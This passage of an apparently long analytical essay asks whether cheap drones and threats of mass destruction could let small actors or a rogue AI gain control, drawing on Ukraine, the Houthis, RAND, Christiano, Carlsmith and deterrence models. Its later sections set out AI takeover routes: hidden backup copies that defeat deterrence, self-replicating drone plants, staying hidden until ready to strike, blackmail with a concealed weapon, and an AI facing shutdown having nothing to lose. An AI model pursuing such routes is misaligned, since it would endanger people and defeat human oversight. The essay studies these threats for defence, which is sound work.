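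Defenders also have cheaper options. The American Coyote, a drone that hunts other drones, costs about $126,500, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down*. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, according to UNIAN's *ПВО нового поколения*. If an attacker launched 100 Shaheds, which together cost $3.5 million, firing once at each would cost the defender about $12.7 million with Coyotes or $300,000 to $500,000 with Ukrainian interceptors.

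| Interceptor | Price per shot | Defender's total | Defender's cost : attacker's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | $3 million | $300 million | 86:1 |
| Coyote | $126,500 | $12.7 million | 3.6:1 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $5,000 | $0.5 million | 1:7 |

The attacker's advantage depends on which interceptors the defender has in stock. In the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American and Gulf batteries fired 943 Patriot missiles at drones and ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 PAC-3 interceptors for the Patriot system in all of 2025.

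### What the price comparison leaves out

A $3 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $500 million power station. If it raises the chance of stopping a drone by 90 percentage points, it is worth firing whenever the drone would do more than about $3.3 million of damage, unless the defender will soon need the missile to stop a more damaging attack.

Interceptors also miss. In Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, the Ukrainian maker of one interceptor drone puts its success rate at 90 percent, up from about 70 percent a few months earlier. At 70 percent, firing one interceptor at each of 100 Shaheds would leave 30 flying, and a second round would leave nine. At $5,000 a shot, the two rounds would cost $650,000. But if each of the nine did $10 million of damage, the defender would lose $90 million, so accuracy would matter much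 more than the price of the interceptors.

Jamming can be cheaper still, because a defender can block a drone's radio link or feed it false satellite signals without using up an interceptor. However, Russia and Ukraine now also use drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the operator or follow a programmed route, and jamming the radio link doesn't affect those. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* therefore recommends several layers of defense. It estimates that these would cost about $74 million for one military base, plus $5 million a year to support. Defending 100 bases would cost a hundred times as much, even though an attacker needs only enough drones to attack one of them.

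The attacker also faces expenses and risks that are easy to overlook. Early in the war, Russia negotiated prices of $193,000 to $290,000 for each Iranian-made Shahed, and the Kyiv Independent reports that mass production in Russia may since have cut the cost to $20,000. A group that wanted only a few hundred drones could not spread the cost of a factory over tens of thousands. It would also need parts from abroad. CSIS cites a study that traced over 80 percent of the Shahed's critical circuit boards and guidance systems to Western suppliers. The majority could also look for and bomb the group's factories, warehouses and launch sites.

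### Trucks full of drones

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine avoided the problem of launch sites by launching drones from trucks inside Russia. Its security service said it used 117 drones, according to Fakti.bg, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft.

Independent counts are much lower. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, estimates that Russia lost 11 bombers and a cargo plane, and US officials put the total at around ten. Journalists using satellite images counted 13 aircraft destroyed, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Wipe Out 13 Russian Warplanes in Deep Strikes*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15, and found drone footage of up to 23 being hit. By these counts, Ukraine used roughly 8 to 12 drones per aircraft destroyed.

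That is an extraordinary amount of damage for small drones to do. Seven of the aircraft in Liang's count were Tu-95MS bombers, about 13 percent of the 52 that Russia was thought to have. But the operation took a year and a half to prepare, and Liang could confirm losses at only two of the four bases Ukraine said it had targeted. The operation also didn't stop Russia's air campaign. In the last week of November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones at Ukraine, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

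### The Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls northwestern Yemen, have had a more lasting effect. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 with missiles as well as drones. By March 2025 they had attacked US warships 174 times and commercial vessels 145 times, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025).

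The Houthis could disrupt trade without sinking many ships because they only had to make the Red Sea route not worth the risk for shipping companies. Axios' *Undeterred Houthi attacks squeeze international trade* (2024) reported that insurance for one passage had risen to 1 percent of a ship's value, while sailing around Africa cost up to $1 million in extra fuel. For a ship worth $100 million, the insurance would cost $1 million, at least as much as the extra fuel. By then, the US Navy had used $1 billion of munitions in the conflict.

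From early 2024 to mid-2026, container traffic through the Suez Canal averaged 11 percent of its 2023 level, according to MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026). American forces bombed the Houthis for 52 days in 2025 and stopped after the group agreed to leave American ships alone, but the Houthis then regrouped, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. *Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that canal traffic was still about 60 percent below normal in January 2026, 100 days after the last attack on a merchant ship.

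The attacks resumed in July 2026, when the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi Arabia. They claimed to have targeted at least nine vessels by August 24, and Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) lists four that officials, a shipping company or a ship's master confirmed. Other shipping has still partly recovered. By October, 36 percent of the container capacity that could take either Suez or the route around Africa went through the canal, compared with 80 percent before the crisis. In late November about 25 ships a day, a third of the earlier number, passed through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Mereja Media's *Shipping lines return to Suez*.

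World trade continued throughout. The detour raised demand for container ships by about 10 percent, and the White House estimated that higher shipping rates probably added 0.6 to 0.7 percent to consumer goods inflation in 2024. The Houthis imposed large costs on much richer opponents for years, but those opponents could bear them.

### How small the attackers were

Ukraine is weaker than Russia, but it has a large army, a capable intelligence service and Western support. The Houthis are a better example of a small actor because they hold only part of a poor country. ICPS's *From Disruption to Coercion* notes that they could threaten a strait without a conventional navy. But their coastline lies beside that narrow shipping lane, and they had support from Iran, which has equipped allied armed groups with drones since 2004, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass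 drone threats*.

A group without state backing could copy the methods but probably not the scale. At $35,000 each, $10 million would buy about 285 Shaheds, which could devastate parts of an unprepared city. But Ukraine kept fighting when Russia launched roughly that many drones at it, including decoys, every day in late November 2026.

### The skeptics and the wars since

The best-known skeptical study, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), came out before most of this fighting. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested three common claims, that drones favor attackers, cancel the advantage of stronger armies, and make close combat unnecessary. They examined wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, often cited as proof of a drone revolution, and rejected all three claims. They argued that air warfare has long been a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones are vulnerable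 to air defenses and jamming. Drones also needed skilled crews and expensive supporting equipment.

Those conclusions were about reusable drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. Cheap drones that explode on their targets don't have to survive the attack. In one week of autumn 2026, Ukraine's General Staff reported stopping 7,225 of 7,947 Russian attack drones near the front (about 91 percent), according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Calcara and colleagues were right that defenders can stop most drones, but 722 still got through. The simpler of the two models Russia used costs about $1,500, so at that success rate Russia would spend about $16,500 on drones for each one that got through.

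Later fighting has also weakened the claim that drones do little for weaker armies, because fiber-optic cables get around jamming and small drones need much less support than large ones. The conclusion about close combat has held up best. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense researcher, argued in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) that drones would not determine who won the war in Ukraine. *Countering the Swarm*, a September 2025 report from her think tank, CNAS, warned that cheap drones had "democratized mass precision fires". Both can be true, since many more armed groups can now hit distant targets accurately, but doing so doesn't necessarily win a war.

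The balance can also shift within months. Ukraine had been stopping about 95 percent of ordinary Shaheds when Russia began using faster, jet-powered ones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reported in October that Ukraine had stopped nearly 60 percent of one jet-powered model over three months. By late November, Ukraine was stopping 77 percent of jet-powered drones, but they still made up most of the drones that got through.

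### Whether larger swarms help the defender

In 2019, when attacks by armed swarms were still speculative, Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that defense against them might improve as both sides built more drones. They contrasted this with missile defense, which doesn't improve when missiles and interceptors increase in proportion. Their formula shows why. If an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them, each interceptor has a probability P of hitting, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of striking the ship, then the expected number of strikes is

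E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Doubling both A and D leaves the exponent unchanged, so it doubles the number of strikes.

Defensive drones might escape this pattern because they can hover near the target, coordinate closely and attack several enemies one after another. Enough of them might cover every approach to a ship. Attackers could still concentrate on one approach, so it matters whether each defending drone can destroy several of them in a row and whether nearby drones can help. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider such a defense plausible but far from certain, and note that guns or other weapons may matter more.

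Ukraine's experience so far looks more like the missile case. Russia launched about 14,700 attack drones in the 27 months to the end of 2024, and about 1,500 reached their targets. According to Zaichenko's *Evolution of threat*, Russia launched nearly 55,000 drones and decoys in 2025, and Ukraine destroyed 85.8 percent of them. About 7,800 escaped destruction, roughly five times the number that had reached their targets in the earlier period, which was more than twice as long. Both sides had greatly expanded their forces by then. The comparison is rough, because some drones that escape destruction hit nothing and the drones have changed. Ukraine also has to protect a whole country, and a defender protecting one ship might reach full coverage much sooner.

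### Why drones need factories

The harm drones can do depends on how many the attacker can build, because they don't copy themselves as pathogens do. Suppose 15 percent of drones got through and each of those killed ten people. Killing 1.2 billion people, the level Bostrom counts as devastation, would take 800 million drones, more than 14,000 times as many as Russia launched in 2025. At $1,500 each, they would cost $1.2 trillion. Strikes on power stations or food supplies could kill many more people per drone, but defenders could repair some of the damage while the attacker built its next batch.

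This makes drones much better for disruption than for ruin. A small actor can use them to close an airport, destroy a few very expensive aircraft or drive ships away from a strait. With soldiers and an ally, it may also win locally. *Yemen's Houthis reach strategic island at mouth of vital shipping lane* (Ghobari, Abouhassira and Cartier, 2026) reports that the Houthis reached Perim, an island in the Bab el-Mandeb strait, in September 2026 after government forces withdrew. In November they took over the area around the strait when those forces pulled back to defend Aden. Drones may have helped, but the Houthis needed fighters to occupy the ground. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites military analyst Amos Fox's argument that drones can't hold territory, seal borders or protect a population. Anyone attempting a takeover would have to do all three worldwide.

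Autonomous manufacturing could remove the limit on numbers. Suppose a plant made 100 drones a day without human workers and built a copy of itself every six months, and each copy did the same. After five years there would be about 1,000 plants making 100,000 drones a day, nearly twice as many as Russia launched in all of 2025. Drone numbers would grow somewhat like an epidemic, although every new plant would need metal, chips, explosives and electricity. No such plant exists, and if one did, the majority could build them too and would start with far more materials, so a rogue AI would have to grow faster or stay hidden until it was ready to strike. The plants' more important products for a takeover might be robots that could patrol streets, guard prisoners and repair power lines, because an AI with enough of them would no longer need human soldiers or workers to hold what its drones had won.

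## Whether mass destruction can be turned into control

An attacker without an army of robots would have to rule through people, and mass destruction kills people. It also wrecks power stations and factories that the attacker may need, and it gives the survivors a strong reason to fight back.

### Survivors, retaliation and repairs

A weapon that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave about 80 million people, more than live in Britain today. Military planners often assume that an occupying force needs about 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying the world would take 160 million personnel today and 1.6 million after the attack. The attacker could ignore the survivors for a while, but they might rebuild, so lasting control would require finding them and keeping them disarmed.

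Some survivors could hit back immediately. Nuclear-armed states keep submarines at sea so they can retaliate even after losing everything on land. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why even advanced AI would struggle to find all these submarines at once. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine may carry 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal to the attacker. Nobody can test such an attack in advance.

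Retaliation is less of a threat to an AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI might not have a "return address" for a counterattack and might keep backup copies of itself. If some of those copies were on the majority's own computers, the majority would have to bomb its own cities to destroy them. But a plague couldn't infect the majority's AIs either, and they could keep hunting for the rogue AI's copies.

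The AI would also have to keep its hardware working. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have about 60 percent left after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. A few copies might survive for a long time on solar power. But ruling would take far more computing power than surviving, as well as machines or people to carry out the AI's orders.

### RAND's study of extinction

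In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. The study considered only whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to.

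| Method | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Possible, but the team couldn't say how likely |
| Extremely potent greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tons without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

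A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone exposed to it, but the AI would still have to find and kill everyone who hadn't been exposed. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole earth uninhabitable.

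According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025), the researchers also considered combined attacks. A pathogen would not need to be as deadly if the attacker fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centers. A small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

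- the goal of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last requirement is also the most important for control. In one of RAND's scenarios, an AI uses drones to spray a virus over populated areas. The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down." An AI that attacked too early would therefore be unable to complete the attack or do anything else.

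### Ruling without killing everyone

An attacker could gain control with far fewer deaths than extinction would require, so RAND's reassuring study about extinction doesn't rule out a takeover. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take power by showing its strength and making resistance seem pointless, and could then kill everyone by any method and at any speed. The reply gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombers killed about 1,150 people in May 1940. That was about one death for every 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered.

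This is a good objection to assuming that takeover is as hard as extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to one of the strongest armies in the world, which had already reached Rotterdam and could occupy the rest of the country. A small actor that destroyed a city would have no such army to occupy the next one. Germany's control also lasted only five years, because the Dutch had powerful allies who kept fighting.

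The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how a ruler can manage with fewer soldiers. Most officials and police officers stayed in their jobs, so the Germans didn't have to replace them. A rogue AI might likewise leave governments in place and give them orders. It would then need a threat frightening enough to make them obey for years.

### Threats the majority can't copy

Christiano lists several exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that a majority can match whatever a minority does to gain influence. One is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. An aligned AI can't make the same threat, because the paperclip-maker doesn't need to breathe or eat. The aligned AI also has to keep people alive because they are still working out what they want, and it depends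 on them to tell it.

Christiano notes that the AI could also be vulnerable, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. If the majority controlled the power stations and chip factories, it could threaten to cut off the AI's supplies. As an extreme precaution, people could put some humans into cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this could work but almost certainly won't be necessary.

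People are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an aligned AI does whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but many would be unwilling to live that way. Persuasion would be especially useful to an attacker that wanted to rule through existing governments, since the attacker wouldn't have to destroy anything.

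Another exception is recklessness. An actor that doesn't care whether the world survives will take risks that more cautious actors won't. For example, it might rush to develop a technology with a 90 percent chance of making the actor much more powerful and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Christiano doubts that this kind of accident is a major danger, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier. But recklessness could also help a blackmailer, because people are more likely to believe a threat from someone who doesn't mind carrying it out.

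Christiano's most striking exception is a bargaining problem in which 99 percent of agents want one thing, 1 percent want another, and the 1 percent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The 99 percent can't copy this strategy, since threatening to destroy the world would only endanger what they already have. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is but could imagine it being "a big deal."

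### When to believe a threat

Whether the majority should give in depends on how likely the blackmailer is to carry out the threat. Suppose the majority cares only about its share of the world's resources, and an attack would leave nothing for anyone. If it refuses a demand for half, it either keeps 99 percent or loses everything. Refusing is better unless the chance of an attack is above about 49 percent. If the demand is smaller, giving in can be better even when an attack is much less likely.

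| Share the blackmailer demands | Share the majority would keep | Giving in is better if the chance of attack is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 100% | Nothing | Never |

Blackmail therefore works best for modest concessions. But most people value their lives more than their property, which strengthens the blackmailer's position. If people valued survival nine times as much as all the world's resources, a 10 percent chance of attack would justify giving up everything, as long as they expected the blackmailer to let them live.

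That expectation is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to take over by blackmail. A government that pays for one more year of peace can stop paying if the blackmailer breaks its word, but it can't undo handing over its weapons and power stations. Larger demands therefore require the majority to put more trust in someone who has just threatened to kill it.

The threat also has to be believable. A blackmailer that owned 1 percent of the world and wanted to keep it would be foolish to destroy everything if others refused its demands. The threat would be more believable from a blackmailer that expected to survive, had nothing to lose or had set up a weapon to go off automatically. An AI whose developers were about to shut it down might have nothing to lose, but it would still have to prove that it had a weapon without revealing the weapon's location. That is easier for a state with submarines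 than for an AI with one hidden laboratory.

### What yielding invites

If the majority gives in once, every other potential blackmailer learns that threats work. If it gave 1 percent of its remaining wealth to each of 100 blackmailers in turn, it would keep about 37 percent of its original wealth. But none of the blackmailers would rule the world, and they might start threatening one another.

The same blackmailer could also make repeated demands. Suppose it started with 1 percent and demanded one more percentage point each time. It would then need 49 successful demands to reach half. If each demand gave the majority a 10 percent chance of finding and disabling the weapon, the blackmailer would have less than a 1 percent chance of reaching half. It would succeed about 61 percent of the time if the risk were only 1 percent per demand. Gradual blackmail is therefore a realistic route to control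 only for an attacker that can stay hidden throughout repeated demands.

The majority would do better if it could commit to refusing every demand. Blackmailers would have no reason to make threats if they knew that nobody would give in, although people who wanted destruction for its own sake might still attack. Such a commitment is hard to keep, because giving in can look much better than taking the risk once the threat is real. Any of the many governments and companies in the majority might also give in secretly. Some governments have paid kidnappers large ransoms even though others refuse to, and many companies pay criminals to unlock their computers.

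A commitment to refuse every demand could also end in disaster. If one blackmailer in a hundred was serious, the majority might avoid 99 concessions and then lose everything. The policy makes most sense when the majority can survive the attack or has a good chance of stopping it, so better defenses would also make refusals more believable.

### Concessions without control

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence of what threats of mass destruction can achieve. Winter-Levy says that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on which side is more powerful than on which is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and stronger conventional forces, but it can't force Russia to give up something Russia cares about enough.

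The ability to threaten mass destruction helps a weak state protect itself more than it helps the state rule others. People usually care more about their own territory and government than a foreign power does, so they will run greater risks to keep them. North Korea, for example, has used its nuclear program to win offers of fuel and aid, and its weapons make invading it very dangerous, but they haven't given it control of South Korea. A demand to rule the world would threaten every government's survival, and states are most willing to resist demands of that kind.

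Even overwhelming superiority may not be enough to gain control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose the political order it wanted. Those enemies were willing to accept enormous losses, and the United States could withdraw. An AI that had nowhere to withdraw to and didn't care how many people it killed might persist longer, so these wars are weaker evidence about AI than about states.

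A threat could also produce a standoff. Carlsmith considers cases in which an AI has so many copies that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every computer to get rid of it, or has weapons that make it too dangerous to fight. People might then share power with it. Carlsmith thinks this situation would already be dire. He also thinks it might not last, because an AI with long-term goals would have reasons and plenty of opportunities to keep gaining power.

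Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, use the term "bounded loss of control" for disasters that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty or damage. They reserve "strict loss of control" for the most severe and permanent disasters, such as extinction. A standoff would count as bounded at first, but ending it could become harder and more damaging each year. The majority would therefore have to use the time the standoff gave it to find the AI's copies or make its weapon harmless.

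### The attacker's dilemma

The majority could deter attacks as well as respond to them. Naci Cankaya argued in 2026 that a world with many powers can stay stable if potential attackers face an "attacker's dilemma." PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* explains that this means making it likely that defenders will catch attackers or stop them before they benefit. Cankaya sees this as an alternative to a single authority that polices everyone else.

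The argument draws on cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies people who would cheat if they could get away with it but don't want to be caught. In one method, one person prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation, and another opens one at random to check it. Someone who tampers with one version has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90 percent. Cheating is still possible, but this may be enough to deter a company that can't risk the embarrassment.

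The same reasoning gives a condition for deterring an attack. Let q be the probability that defenders catch the attacker in time to stop the attack, G the attacker's gain if it succeeds, and L its loss if they catch it. Attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L.

The majority can therefore deter the attack by keeping q above G ÷ (G + L). If the attacker would gain 100 from success and lose 300 if caught, a detection probability above 25 percent is enough. If it would lose only 100, the probability must be above 50 percent.

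Cankaya adds that larger plots should be easier to detect, because they involve more steps and every member can expose the others. This is a good reason to expect a conspiracy to take over the world to be harder to hide than a plan to rob a bank, but it applies less well to an AI that carries out most of the plot with copies of itself, since the copies may have no reason to inform on one another.

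Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who may blame the wrong attacker. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, which encourages the others to attack too. A world with many AIs could have this problem, because each AI could hope that people would blame another for its attack.

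Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms helps deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the defender can't tell who is responsible. Waiting for too much certainty before retaliating can also weaken deterrence. The defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, though promising to retaliate more in every case isn't always best. For the majority, monitoring that identifies an attacker may therefore be more useful than monitoring that only shows an attack is under way.

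### Attackers who escape the dilemma

Seth Herd replied to Cankaya that the argument assumes people would survive an attack, could punish whoever was responsible, and can monitor everywhere an attack might come from. Herd thinks a superintelligent AI could make these assumptions false by hiding some of its assets and inventing new weapons. Retaliation wouldn't deter a sufficiently ruthless owner if it couldn't destroy the AI's backups or the few people the owner cared about.

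Hidden backups reduce L, the attacker's loss if caught. If the attacker would gain 100 from success but lose only 5 if caught, defenders would have to catch it more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. If it would lose nothing, no detection probability below 100 percent would deter it. New weapons might also reduce q, the probability of detection, because defenders wouldn't know what to look for. And if the attack succeeded completely, nobody would be left to punish the attacker.

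Herd accepts that the attacker's dilemma might work while AIs are only about as capable as people, but he doubts this period would last long unless those AIs agreed to stop anyone from building a superintelligent one. But until an AI has a hidden base, it has much to lose, so the majority can still deter it.

Deterrence also fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members would attack regardless of the penalty. If defenders had a 25 percent chance of catching each attempt, about three-quarters would still get through. But someone who wants to enjoy power has to survive, and the majority can threaten that.

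### Estimates of takeover

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability of this step | Probability of reaching this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
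| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that wouldn't seek power is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The result was about 5 percent, but Carlsmith called it unstable. Lower and higher guesses for each step gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent. Reviewers' estimates ranged even more widely, from far below 1 percent to well over half. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

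These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers already sell AI agents that can make long plans and break into hardened simulated networks, so the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and keeping the rest would give an overall probability of about 10 percent, but this isn't a current forecast because the probabilities of the later steps may have changed too.

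Carlsmith also warns that long chains of probabilities can mislead. People may hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. When they estimate a step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. And AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps happening.

An advantage for small actors would matter most at the fifth step, where Carlsmith asks whether a very costly failure would grow into permanent disempowerment. People might well recover from a failure that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, and shut down the AIs responsible. They would be less likely to recover if even a small AI could defeat everyone else. Raising the probability of the fifth step from 40 to 80 percent would double the overall probability, from about 5 to 10 percent.

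Cheap weapons could also make the fourth step more likely by letting weaker AIs do a trillion dollars of damage. This wouldn't necessarily increase the risk of takeover. If the probability of such damage rose from 65 to 90 percent, but the additional attacks all came from AIs too weak to take over, the probability of the fifth step would fall from 40 to about 29 percent, and the overall risk of takeover would stay the same.

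The fifth step in Carlsmith's estimate covers more than control, because an AI that killed everyone and then stopped working would also have disempowered humanity. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people cause using obedient AI, so a small group that caused one would add to the risk of ruin without changing any of his six numbers.

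## Whether the defenses would leave a world of many powers

If the majority can't survive an attack, it has to prevent one, and that gives power to whoever is in charge of prevention. Prevention may require watching people, controlling who gets dangerous technology, or overruling a government that won't cooperate. An authority strong enough to do this everywhere would end the multipolar world it was protecting, and might become the permanent ruler that people wanted to avoid.

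Four proposals address this dilemma. Bostrom describes much stronger policing and global governance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep the most dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner argues for preparing society before those capabilities spread. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that protect people.

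| Response | How it works | What it assumes | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policing and global governance | Authorities in every country stop people who are preparing mass destruction | Preparations are visible and the authorities stay trustworthy | One state refuses, or somebody captures the system |
| Nonproliferation | Governments track chips, and developers guard and restrict their models | Dangerous capabilities stay expensive or secret | The capabilities become cheap |
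| Resilience | Society prepares between the first warning and the spread of a capability | Warnings come early and people act on them | AI improves faster than people can prepare |
| Defensive acceleration | Inventors spread protective technology that needs no central authority | Every serious weapon has an affordable defense | One weapon doesn't |

### Watching everyone

Bostrom first considers milder measures that governments could take, which are censoring dangerous information, restricting materials, threatening punishment and assessing risks more carefully. He thinks each would help against some dangers but not all, because other people can rediscover a secret, the materials may be as common as glass, and some attackers don't fear punishment. His general remedy is preventive policing that can catch attackers while they are still preparing.

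His most extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. At Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 per person, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 percent of world output. He thinks the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

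False alarms could be a bigger problem than the price. Suppose one person in a million is a potential attacker, or 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI flagged 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every potential attacker. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been lost, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require the AI and the officers together to wrongly accuse no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

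Every country would also have to take part. If one person could release a disease that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of concern for their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore pairs policing with global governance. He notes that a single superpower could in theory provide that governance by imposing the measures on all other states, which would leave one power in charge.

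Governments may not be able to wait until the danger is obvious, because a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. Bostrom also points out that governments took only limited steps toward nuclear disarmament during decades when everyone accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. States could build the surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused, though Bostrom acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which any later government could switch on.

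The designers could make abuse harder by requiring several independent groups to approve each use. Bostrom still warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the protection would outweigh these dangers.

Freedom tags would also be a poor defense against a rogue AI. They might reveal a person helping it, but not copies of the AI making plans on rented computers, so the authorities would have to monitor data centers too.

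### Keeping capabilities from rogue actors

Nonproliferation requires much less surveillance, at least at first. The plan that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would track AI chips, protect the parameters of powerful models, and build in safeguards against misuse. It would also let rival great powers keep their own AI.

Toner objects that this plan would become more intrusive and less effective over time. Although the best AI keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching what the best AI could do a few years ago keeps falling. Terrorists need only an AI that is good enough for their attack. Suppose a model that can help a novice shut down a power grid costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost falls by a factor of ten each year. It would cost $1 million after three years and $10,000 after five. The authorities could begin by watching a few companies but would end up watching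 anyone with a good computer.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb required less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect. Real nuclear weapons are easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI chips are a weaker bottleneck because a given chip can do more each year as methods improve.

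Toner doesn't reject all controls. Restricting chip exports can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but it could limit who builds the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips used to train the newest models. Controls are therefore more promising against a small actor that needs the newest AI than against one that can manage with an older model.

These defenses also give power to whoever decides who gets access. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that if a government approves AI releases by unclear rules, approval may depend on a company's relations with officials as much as on safety. It adds that reviewing releases does nothing about dangerous models that a company uses only internally. The company's leaders could have powerful AI that nobody outside the company could check or match.

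### Preparing before capabilities spread

Toner would treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", during which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controls on AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they also obstruct beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

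Defenders can use the newest AI during this period, but Toner emphasizes that much of the work doesn't involve AI. It includes training the staff of water and power companies, stockpiling masks and planning how to restore services after an attack. Local governments and private companies can do a lot of this without waiting for a world authority, so power stays spread out.

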